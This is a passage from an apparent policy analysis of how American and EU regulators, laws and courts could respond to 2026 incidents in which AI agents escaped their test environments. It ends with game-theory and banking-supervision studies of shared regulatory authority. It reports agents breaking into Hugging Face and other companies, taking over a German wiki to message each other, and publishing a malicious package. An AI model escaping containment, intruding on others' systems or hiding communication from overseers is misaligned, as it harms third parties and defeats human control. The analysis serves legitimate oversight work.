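OpenAI may not be able to claim it didn't know that agents sometimes get out, given the warnings its staff had in May and early July. But the Justice Department's standard seems to require something close to knowing that a particular agent is inside a particular company's computers. Repeated incidents are therefore better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of criminal intent, at least until staff learn of a break-in in progress and let it continue.

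### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it without proving that anyone intended a break-in. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

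Some of the experts Johnson consulted suggested that the FTC could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. A deception case would need a misleading claim, such as a public assurance that tests were safely sealed off. Unfairness fits the breach better, because Hugging Face's users could hardly have protected themselves against a test they knew nothing about. The FTC would still have to show that those users suffered substantial injury, and OpenAI could answer that testing dangerous abilities before release benefits everyone. The FTC would then have to argue about how OpenAI tested, since few people would want it not to test at all.

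Before bringing a case, the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions, which may be its most useful power here. Its power to punish is weaker, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It first obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

In early October, Johnson's sources were still discussing FTC action as a possibility. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may not learn how far one has progressed until it ends in a complaint or settlement.

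### The agencies with technical expertise

CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, knows more about advanced models than a typical prosecutor does, but developers work with it voluntarily and it cannot compel them to do anything. It could have advised OpenAI on containment before July, but could not have ordered the company to stop a test.

CAISI is formally part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce, but its staff reportedly answer informally to the White House. If so, the officials who set its priorities may not be the ones who answer to Congress for them, and an affected company would find it harder to know whom to ask why the centre did or didn't examine a test.

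The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has somewhat more legal force. It can direct federal civilian agencies, but not private AI developers, to fix security problems. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, requires CISA to write rules under which organisations in critical sectors must report serious incidents within 72 hours. CISA can subpoena those that fail to report.

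That law places the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident. If such a rule covered Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have to report being attacked, but OpenAI would have no matching duty to report that its agents had attacked someone. OpenAI might conceivably have to report as a victim, because the agents broke into its own systems too. According to KQED, California's ordinary data-breach law likewise requires hacked companies to disclose a breach, but no comparable rule requires AI developers to publicly disclose that a model has escaped.

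### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

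This audit requirement could reach further into testing than any of the laws above. An outside auditor with access to a company's internal controls might notice that an evaluation environment has a weak point, or that nobody has clear authority to stop a test. However, the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start work without agreed standards.

The accord is also voluntary. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and no outsider can sue to enforce the promise. American regulators supervised the large investment banks by consent before the 2008 crisis, and it went badly. If a company falsely claimed in public to be keeping its commitments, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, which might give the accord some indirect legal force.

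### Civil suits and the Hawley–Murphy bill

Companies and people harmed by an agent can themselves sue under the CFAA if a violation caused them damage or loss, but they would face much the same argument about intent as a prosecutor. A negligence claim looks more promising. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that plaintiffs would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this gets easier as incidents become more frequent.

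Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to keeping a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner did not intend what the tiger did, but knew it was possible. Tucker (2026) quotes him in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* and found legal experts much more doubtful about criminal cases, given the agents' autonomy and the lack of evidence that anyone designed them to hack outsiders.

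A civil suit needs a willing plaintiff. Hugging Face, which has the most obvious claim, has chosen not to sue OpenAI. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has brought a civil suit, but an advocacy group generally has a harder time than a hacked company showing the kind of injury that courts require. If a suit gets past early motions to dismiss, though, the plaintiff can demand internal documents. No state AI law allows a regulator to do that after an incident of this size.

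In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". This would help clarify who is responsible when no human carried out the break-in. Bailey doubts that it would solve the problem, partly because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. The bill's effect would depend heavily on the state of mind it requires. If prosecutors still had to prove that an operator intended a break-in, the bill would help them little. Without that requirement, an operator could face criminal liability for an honest mistake in a network setting, which might lead developers to test or disclose less.

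### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration holds that existing law suffices. In line with that view, Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June, directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. The administration has also resisted separate state regimes. KPMG notes that a December 2025 executive order aims to limit state AI laws that the White House considers excessive, and that it is unclear whether the California, New York and Illinois laws will face a challenge under it.

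The argument for relying on existing law has some merit. Prosecutors, the FTC, state attorneys general and the civil courts can together obtain documents, impose penalties and award damages. A new AI statute would take time to write, and models might have changed by the time it took effect. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also works well against a criminal who uses an AI agent to steal from a company, because that person intends the unauthorized access.

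Critics reply that a test gone wrong is a different case. An order to prioritise a law cannot change what prosecutors must prove under it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. Arnold told MIT Technology Review that the incidents show the law isn't ready. The authorities that can compel documents may choose whether to use their powers, so their involvement depends on whether someone complains or the press reports an incident. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. The company probably had no legal duty to disclose either incident, and did not do so until outside researchers found them.

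Congress has held hearings, and some members have asked OpenAI for records, with little success. A committee could issue a subpoena, but individual members cannot.

The table lists each authority's position on the Hugging Face breach. "Unknown" means the public accounts cited here do not establish what the authority did.

| Authority | Power or duty | Trigger | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Duty to review developers' reports; no power under SB 53 to inspect | Report of a critical safety incident, due within 15 days of discovery | Said the breach did not meet the threshold |
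| California attorney general | Power to sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; general powers under other laws | Missed report, misleading statement or breach of the company's own framework | Announced an investigation |
| New York and Illinois agencies | Will receive incident reports | Same definition of an incident, with a 72-hour deadline | None; laws not yet in effect |
| FBI and Justice Department | Power to investigate and prosecute | Intentional access without authorisation | Alerted by Hugging Face; no charges by 13 October |
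| FTC | Power to demand documents and bring a case | Unfair or deceptive practice | Unknown |
| CAISI | Voluntary testing and guidance; cannot compel | The developer's agreement | Unknown |
| CISA | Power to direct federal civilian agencies; duty to write reporting rules for critical sectors | Serious incident at a covered organisation | Unknown |
| White House | Voluntary accord; cannot compel under it | A company's signature | Six companies to hire auditors by 31 December |
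| Civil courts | Duty to decide cases brought before them | Suit by a party with a recognised injury | LASST has sued; Hugging Face has chosen not to |
| Congress | Power to legislate and, through committees, to subpoena | Enough votes | Hearings, requests for records and the Hawley–Murphy bill |

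## How the EU AI Act divides responsibility for testing

The European Union passed a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, and it applies in stages. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most advanced models and has been able to enforce the act's rules for them since 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. But most of the act's duties apply only if a company puts a product on the European market, and the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

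### Models and systems

The act treats general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. A system is what people use, typically a model combined with an interface, instructions and tools. An agent that books flights is a system, and the model that chooses its next step is one component of it.

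The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Providers of the most powerful models, which are classed as posing "systemic risk", must assess and reduce dangers that include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe and lawful, supervise most AI systems.

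The act's rules for an AI system depend on how the system is used. The act bans a few practices and requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. A general shopping or coding agent would not normally be high-risk.

### When one company makes both

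Suppose a Dutch travel firm builds a booking agent on Claude. The Dutch authority supervises the agent, and the AI Office supervises the model. If Anthropic built the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both under Article 75.

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, but it didn't specify whether national authorities kept their own powers over them. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It also extended the rule to cases where two companies in the same group make the model and the system. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

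The Omnibus also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach by a company the office supervises. The office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to act or why it will not. American agencies rarely have to explain a decision not to enforce. But four months is a long time for a live security problem, and the national authority must have good reason to suspect a breach before it can ask.

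This arrangement could still split one test between two supervisors. The AI Office's exclusive authority covers a company that uses a system only if that company made the system or belongs to the same corporate group as its maker. An outside evaluator such as Irregular would probably count as a separate user. If the act applied to its tests at all, the sponsor would answer to the AI Office and the evaluator to a national authority.

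### The exclusion for testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the act until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that testers must still obey other EU law and that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

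The act defines "testing in real-world conditions" narrowly, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the act's requirements. This easily covers a company trying out a hiring tool on real applicants. It is a poor fit for an agent that breaks into another system from a supposedly sealed environment, because nobody planned to test the agent on that system.

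The European Parliament and the member states approved the Omnibus in June, just before the Hugging Face breach. They rewrote several testing rules but left Article 2(8) unchanged.

### Tests under supervision

A company that wants a regulator involved can apply to join a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which may include testing in real-world conditions. The authority supervises the tests for a limited time before release and can suspend them if a serious risk cannot be reduced. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the act but remains liable for any damage to third parties.

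Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally required. The AI Office may, but need not, set up another at EU level for the systems it supervises. Smaller companies would get priority there over OpenAI and Anthropic, which would not have to join.

Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* dates these rules to 2 August 2026. Most requirements for the high-risk systems themselves come later because of the Omnibus: on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A test under Article 60 works as follows:

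1. The developer writes a plan setting out the test's aims, methods, location, duration and monitoring. It submits this to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place.
2. The authority approves the plan or rejects it. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. The developer registers the test. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative there. The test can last six months, with one possible extension of six more.
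4. Participants give informed consent under Article 61, after learning what the test is for and how long it will last. They can withdraw at any time and have their personal data deleted.
5. Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
6. If a serious incident occurs, the developer reports it and fixes the problem immediately. If it can't, it must suspend or end the test.

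Under Article 76, the authority can order changes to a test or stop it. It may act on information from any third party, including someone the test has harmed. None of the American laws that might have applied to the 2026 incidents gives an agency this much control before anything goes wrong.

The consent rule has a large gap because it protects only the people who take part in a test. If an agent enters a company's server by mistake, the rule protects neither the company nor its customers.

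Article 60, as amended by the Omnibus, still directs the developer to submit its test plan to the national authority where the test takes place, even if Article 75 has put the system under the AI Office. The plan should presumably go to the AI Office, since it now has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems.

### An unreleased agent on someone else's server

Suppose a Californian developer is testing a general-purpose agent built on one of its unreleased models. The test environment has an internet connection that nobody knows about. The agent uses it to enter a Belgian delivery company's server and copies some customer files.

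The agent is not high-risk, so Articles 60, 61 and 76 do not apply. The developer did not need a plan, approval or consent, and no market surveillance authority can use Article 76 to stop the test. Article 57 does not apply either, because the developer never joined a sandbox.

The developer can argue that the act doesn't apply because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. A regulator might reply that the test took place in real-world conditions once the agent reached a real server. The legal definition of testing in real-world conditions favours the developer, since the developer did not intend to test the agent there.

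Winning that argument would not help the regulator much. It would bring the test back within the act, but the act's detailed rules for real-world testing cover only high-risk systems, so the regulator would have no test procedure to enforce for this agent.

A regulator would do better to look at the model. If it counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the developer should have assessed the danger of losing control of it, and may have to report the break-in under Article 55. But the definition of a general-purpose model in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The developer would argue that its unreleased model is one of these.

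| Rule | What it would require | Position in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | A sandbox plan agreed with an authority | Does not apply; the developer did not join a sandbox |
| Articles 60, 61 and 76 | A test plan, approval, consent and supervision | Do not apply; the agent is not high-risk |
| Article 2(8) | Nothing; it excludes testing before release | Disputed; depends partly on whether an accidental escape is real-world testing |
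| Article 55 | Risk assessment and reports of serious incidents | Disputed; depends on whether the model counts as being on the market |
| Article 75 | Supervision of the agent by the AI Office | Applies only if the agent falls within the act |
| Data protection law | Notice of a personal data breach | Applies to the Belgian company; less clear for the developer |
| Cybersecurity law | Notice of a significant incident | Applies to the Belgian company if its sector and size are covered |

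### Does the act cover a model's whole life?

The Commission believes its powers reach further than the developer in this example would like. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". On this view, the duties start with the main training run, long before release.

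Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market or is put into service. He thinks experts have not yet agreed on what the office can do about an unreleased model.

The wording of the act strongly supports Gori's point. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. A laboratory that tests its own prototype in California has not supplied it to anyone. "Putting into service" can include a company's own use of a system, but only "in the Union" and for the intended purpose.

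The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing might count as placing a model on the market. It plans to decide case by case. The act's preamble gives this view some support. It exempts a company's own models when the company uses them for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, so internal use that does affect people's rights might be covered. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

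The Commission has a better argument about models that a company goes on to release. The act expects providers to evaluate their most powerful models before placing them on the market, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. A duty to find dangers before release would make little sense if it began only on the release date. But a developer often does not know during a test whether it will release the model. If the earlier duties apply only when a model is later released, nobody can be sure of the developer's obligations during testing, when they matter most.

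The exclusion does not apply to tests of a model that is already on the market. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had been on sale since 2025. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to the Hugging Face breach, because one of the two models involved was unreleased. OpenAI holds that model chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

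Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the act would need an update if the exclusion turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects the view that it covers them, because that would leave a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent escaped. Such a gap would be bad, but courts may still find that it follows from the text, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

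### What must be reported, and what OpenAI reported

Under Article 55, a company whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
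- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is vaguer and much lower than California's, which requires death, injury or a connection to catastrophic risk. A computer break-in is not on the list, so it qualifies only if it causes something that is.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it gives companies two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The first report must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events. Later reports add an analysis of the causes, including any relevant near misses. California asks for much less detail, only a "short and plain statement."

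OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. Commission officials told Foo, a Reuters reporter, on 31 July that both companies had informed them of their incidents before going public. So at least one authority heard about the Hugging Face breach by 21 July, although the officials did not give a date. OpenAI also formally reported the breach under the act.

It is less clear what OpenAI did about the German wiki. Its agents had taken over the wiki in the spring, filled it with about 18,000 posts, and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed an incident report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the episode. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki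 weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. If they filed a report only after outside researchers exposed the incident, the report would be hard to call prompt.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, the software registry its agents used in May. Outside researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says they used the site for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Soares says the act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be to require one, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

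OpenAI's reading is arguable. Nobody has shown measurable damage from the wiki episode, and the code has no obvious reporting deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete harm. Yet such episodes can be valuable warnings. Both took place before the Hugging Face breach, and a regulator that knew about them could have asked OpenAI in June how well it was containing its agents. A lower reporting threshold would not have revealed Anthropic's January break-in any sooner, though, because the company didn't notice it until August.

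### Data protection and cybersecurity authorities

Data protection authorities can act before a product launches. The act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in force, and Article 2(8) requires testers to follow other EU law. In the Belgian example, the delivery company would have to notify its data protection authority if the copied files put customers at risk. The developer might also be held responsible for the data its agent took, although whether the GDPR applies to a test run in California depends on the developer's ties to Europe.

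The authority's mandate is limited to personal data. It could order the developer to delete the customer files, but if the agent had copied only software code, the authority would have no jurisdiction.

Cybersecurity authorities receive reports of break-ins from the victims. Under an EU directive known as NIS2, organisations in important sectors must report significant incidents they suffer to a national authority, much as the American law on critical infrastructure requires. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides expertise and is working with the Commission on the 2026 incidents, but it cannot order a developer to change a test.

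One event can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's commentary on the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems. The Belgian company might have to file two reports about an attack it barely understands. The developer holds the logs that show what happened, but if it is right about the testing exclusion, it would not have to file a report under the AI Act.

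### The AI Office's first requests

By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the act. Some requests concerned summaries of training data. Others went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

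Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the EU was investigating both over their agents' break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. In mid-October the office was still gathering information, and lawyers were arguing that the testing exclusion put the incidents outside its authority.

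A company that refuses to answer on that ground risks a fine. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The AI Office can therefore learn much about a company's tests even while its authority over them is in dispute. It also has at least a third company to question, because Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cyber test in the same week that Euractiv wrote about the missing RubyGems report.

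Experts disagree about what the office could do with the answers. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the office can only impose fines and cannot restrict models from the European market. Soares reports that it can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act does allow such requests, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, so the two views differ less than they seem to.

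Withdrawal from the market is a poor remedy for a testing accident, since the model may never have been on sale, as with OpenAI's prototype. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can always say it has stopped using one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

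That would come much closer to what went wrong in July. To enforce it, the AI Office would need people who can judge whether a test environment is really sealed. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, believes the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them quickly.

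## Why several regulators with authority may all fail to act

A regulator can fail to act because it lacks money, expertise or political backing, which is Benifei's worry about the AI Office. When several regulators have authority over the same risk, each may also fail to act because it leaves the work to the others. Scholars have studied this problem for decades, mostly outside AI. Some think a second regulator makes the public safer. Whether it does depends largely on whether an agency works less hard when it knows that another could do the job.

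### The regulatory commons

In 2003 the legal scholar William Buzbee named the problem the "regulatory commons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until the grass is gone. Regulators who share a problem fail in the opposite way, by doing too little about it.

Buzbee looks at what an agency can expect to gain by acting. Suppose five agencies could each investigate field tests of AI agents. The first to act has to hire specialists, learn the technology and take on companies with excellent lawyers. It can't control the other four, whose decisions may undermine its work. It carries the whole burden but has to share the credit if things go well. An agency that stays out risks little, because the public seldom singles out one agency for a problem that all five ignored.

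Legislators can have similar reasons to leave a split mandate alone. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) notes that members of Congress can take credit for popular decisions and blame agencies they don't oversee when things go wrong. Congressional committees are also reluctant to give up oversight of an agency. Other overlaps arise by accident, as Congress adds powers to old statutes over many years and may end up with an arrangement that nobody would vote for as a whole. Freeman and Rossi expect Congress to be more willing to fix these accidental overlaps.

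Jacob Gersen, also a legal scholar, wrote in 2006 about both overlapping jurisdiction and "underlapping" jurisdiction, in which the law assigns part of a problem to no agency. The two can look the same from outside, because in either case no agency acts. In July 2026, for example, California's emergency office had no power under SB 53 to inspect OpenAI, while the Federal Trade Commission could have demanded documents. So only the FTC, if it did nothing, could have been leaving the work to others.

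### The volunteer's dilemma

When many people notice a hazard, one phone call is enough to get it dealt with, but *Let George Do It* explains that the hazard goes unreported if everybody believes someone else will call. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of something that benefits all their members. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) turned the problem into a game simple enough to solve.

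Suppose any one of *n* agencies could stop a dangerous test. Each agency gains *b* if at least one of them acts, but an agency that acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. An agency should therefore act if no other agency will, and hold back if another will.

The usual solution looks for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every agency holds back with the same probability, *q*, and none could do better by changing its own behaviour. The calculation has four steps:

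1. An agency that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain.
2. An agency that holds back gets *b* unless all the others hold back too. The chance of that is *q*^(*n*−1), so the agency can expect *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).
3. The two amounts must be equal, since otherwise every agency would simply choose the better option. This gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).
4. Nobody acts if all *n* agencies hold back. The chance of that is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

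If the burden of acting is half of what an agency gains (*c*/*b* = 0.5), a sole agency always acts, because its net gain, *b* − *c*, is positive. With two agencies, each acts half the time, and the chance that neither acts is 25%. The chance that no agency acts rises to 35% with three agencies and 44% with six, when each acts only about 13% of the time.

The agencies don't benefit from this either. Each can expect *b* − *c*, the same as it would get by always acting. The benefit lost when no agency acts offsets the work each agency saves by sometimes holding back.

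The burden of acting matters at least as much as the number of agencies. If that burden, *c*, is a tenth of the benefit, *b*, six agencies will all hold back only 6% of the time, but if it is nine tenths, they will do so 88% of the time. The burden can be much smaller for a regulator that already has a developer's logs and staff who can read them than for one that has to start with a subpoena.

### How far the model fits real agencies

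The model assumes that the agencies are identical, know how many others there are, and decide at the same time without consulting each other. It also assumes that action by one agency is enough and that an agency benefits equally whether it or another agency acts. Few real cases meet all of these conditions.

Agencies differ, and *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) models players who differ in the burden of acting and in what they gain. The equilibrium in which everyone acts at random leads to the odd prediction that, if the gains are equal, the player with the lightest burden acts least often. That player will hold back only if the others are very likely to act, so in this equilibrium the others act more often. Experiments contradicted this prediction. Theories in which players settle on an obvious candidate predicted the results better, although some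 diffusion of responsibility remained.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular player always acts and the rest never do. The public then gets full protection, and only one agency bears the burden of acting. But every agency has to know which one that is. A law that names a lead agency can make this clear, and so can an obvious difference in expertise. No American agency is an obvious candidate for a test that spills onto other people's computers, because CAISI knows the models but can't compel anyone, and the FBI, which has that power, looks for crimes.

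Agencies can also watch each other before they decide whether to act. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that the choice then becomes how long to wait in the hope that someone else acts first. An agency may well act eventually, but harm can occur during the delay. For example, the malicious package that Claude published ran on 15 systems within about an hour.

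Working together may reduce each agency's burden. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the burden of volunteering falls steeply as more players join in. If that burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to act. A joint investigation might have this effect if the agencies shared logs and experts, but not if each demanded its own copy of everything and repeated the same interviews.

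A sole agency is certain to act only if *c* is less than *b*, and *b* is the agency's own gain, which may be far smaller than the public's. An agency with a small budget and a hostile legislature may lose more by acting than it gains. Making it solely responsible would then achieve little unless the law also required it to act and provided the money.

The model is therefore a reason to worry about shared authority, but the 2026 incidents are only weak evidence for it. Legal obstacles, such as the need to prove intent, could explain much of the American inaction even if no agency was waiting for another. Not every authority held back, since California's attorney general announced an investigation. The public record doesn't show whether any authority stayed out because it expected others to step in.

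### The case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in 1969, when reformers tended to treat it as waste. Engineers put backup systems in aircraft because any single part may fail, and Landau thought duplication could make public administration more reliable in the same way.

If agencies fail independently, each additional agency makes it much less likely that all of them will miss a dangerous test. Suppose each agency has a 0.3 chance of missing it. The chance that two agencies both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. With three agencies the chance falls to 0.027, and with six to about 0.0007. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection might still find a fault if the bureau in charge of drilling failed to enforce its safety standards.

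But agencies often depend on the same information. Suppose that in one case out of ten the developer doesn't notice that its agent has escaped, so no agency hears about it. If each agency still misses 30% of cases overall, and its other misses are independent of the other agencies', two agencies will both miss about 14% of cases and six will all miss about 10%. Adding more agencies can't bring the figure below 10%. Until Anthropic discovered its January break-in, a dozen agencies waiting for its report would have known no more about it than a single agency would.

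The table compares these calculations with the volunteer's dilemma, with *c*/*b* at 0.5. Each figure is the probability that no agency deals with the problem.

| Number of agencies | Volunteer's dilemma | Independent failures | Failures with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.0007 | 0.10 |

The columns differ so much because officials, unlike backup parts, may do less when someone else is already doing the job. A 2003 model by the political scientist Michael Ting accounts for this, and it supports redundancy only in some circumstances. A second agency helps most when the legislature wants something that both agencies would rather not do, since the legislature then can't rely on either of them alone. It helps less if one agency already shares the legislature's aims, because that agency would probably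 have done the work by itself and now has a reason to do less.

Adding a second agency may not improve oversight if it makes both agencies less careful. For example, if one agency working alone would miss 30% of dangerous tests, but adding a second makes each miss 55%, the two together still miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), assuming their misses are independent. The public then pays for two agencies and gets no more protection than one would provide. If the agencies become any less careful, they miss more dangerous tests together than one would alone.

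Whether to add a second regulator depends on what is wrong with the first. If the first is close to the industry or doesn't care about the risk, a second is a sensible precaution. If it is willing to act but short of staff, the money for a second regulator would probably do more good in the first one's budget.

### State and federal supervisors at the same banks

These claims are hard to test on real agencies because agencies with different mandates usually oversee different firms. American banking provides an unusually good comparison. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The two take turns examining many of these banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank's soundness.

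Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation to compare the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank. Financial firms can sometimes choose their regulator, but the schedule kept a bank in trouble from arranging for the more lenient supervisor to come next. Differences between banks therefore could not explain any systematic change in ratings from one supervisor to the other.

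The federal supervisors were much tougher than the state ones, lowering ratings almost twice as often. At banks that alternated between a state supervisor and the Federal Reserve, the Fed made 76% of the downgrades. At those that alternated between a state supervisor and the FDIC, the FDIC made 65%. Banks also reported worse assets, lower returns and more capital in reserve under federal supervision. The quality of their loans presumably didn't change each time the supervisor did, so a likely explanation is that federal examiners made banks admit to losses sooner.

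State supervisors then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. A second inspector can evidently undo the first one's work as well as catch its mistakes.

Leniency also seems to have done harm. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and banks there repaid less of the government assistance they had received. This part of the evidence is weaker, because states differ in many ways and lenient supervisors were not assigned to them at random.

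In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues thought that the industry's influence over its regulators could explain some of the differences between states. In the published version, they found no support for self-interest as a cause, including the hope of a later job in banking. They instead attributed the differences to state supervisors giving different weight to the local economy and, to some extent, having different resources. During a downturn, a state official may see a reason to go easy on a local lender that a federal official would consider weak.

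The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) sent the economists comments on the early version of their paper. Some state regulators disputed the data and objected that two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks. Those affiliations are a fair reason to look hard at how the team interpreted its results, but a less convincing reason to doubt the basic comparison, since the law set the rotation.

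The study doesn't test the volunteer's dilemma, because only one supervisor was on duty at a time and each knew when it was on duty. It does undermine the assumption that agencies with the same rules are interchangeable. The results partly support Landau, because the federal examiners often acted where the state ones had not. But a bank's problems could go unaddressed until the federal supervisor's next turn, and Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2012 that inconsistent oversight can delay corrective action.

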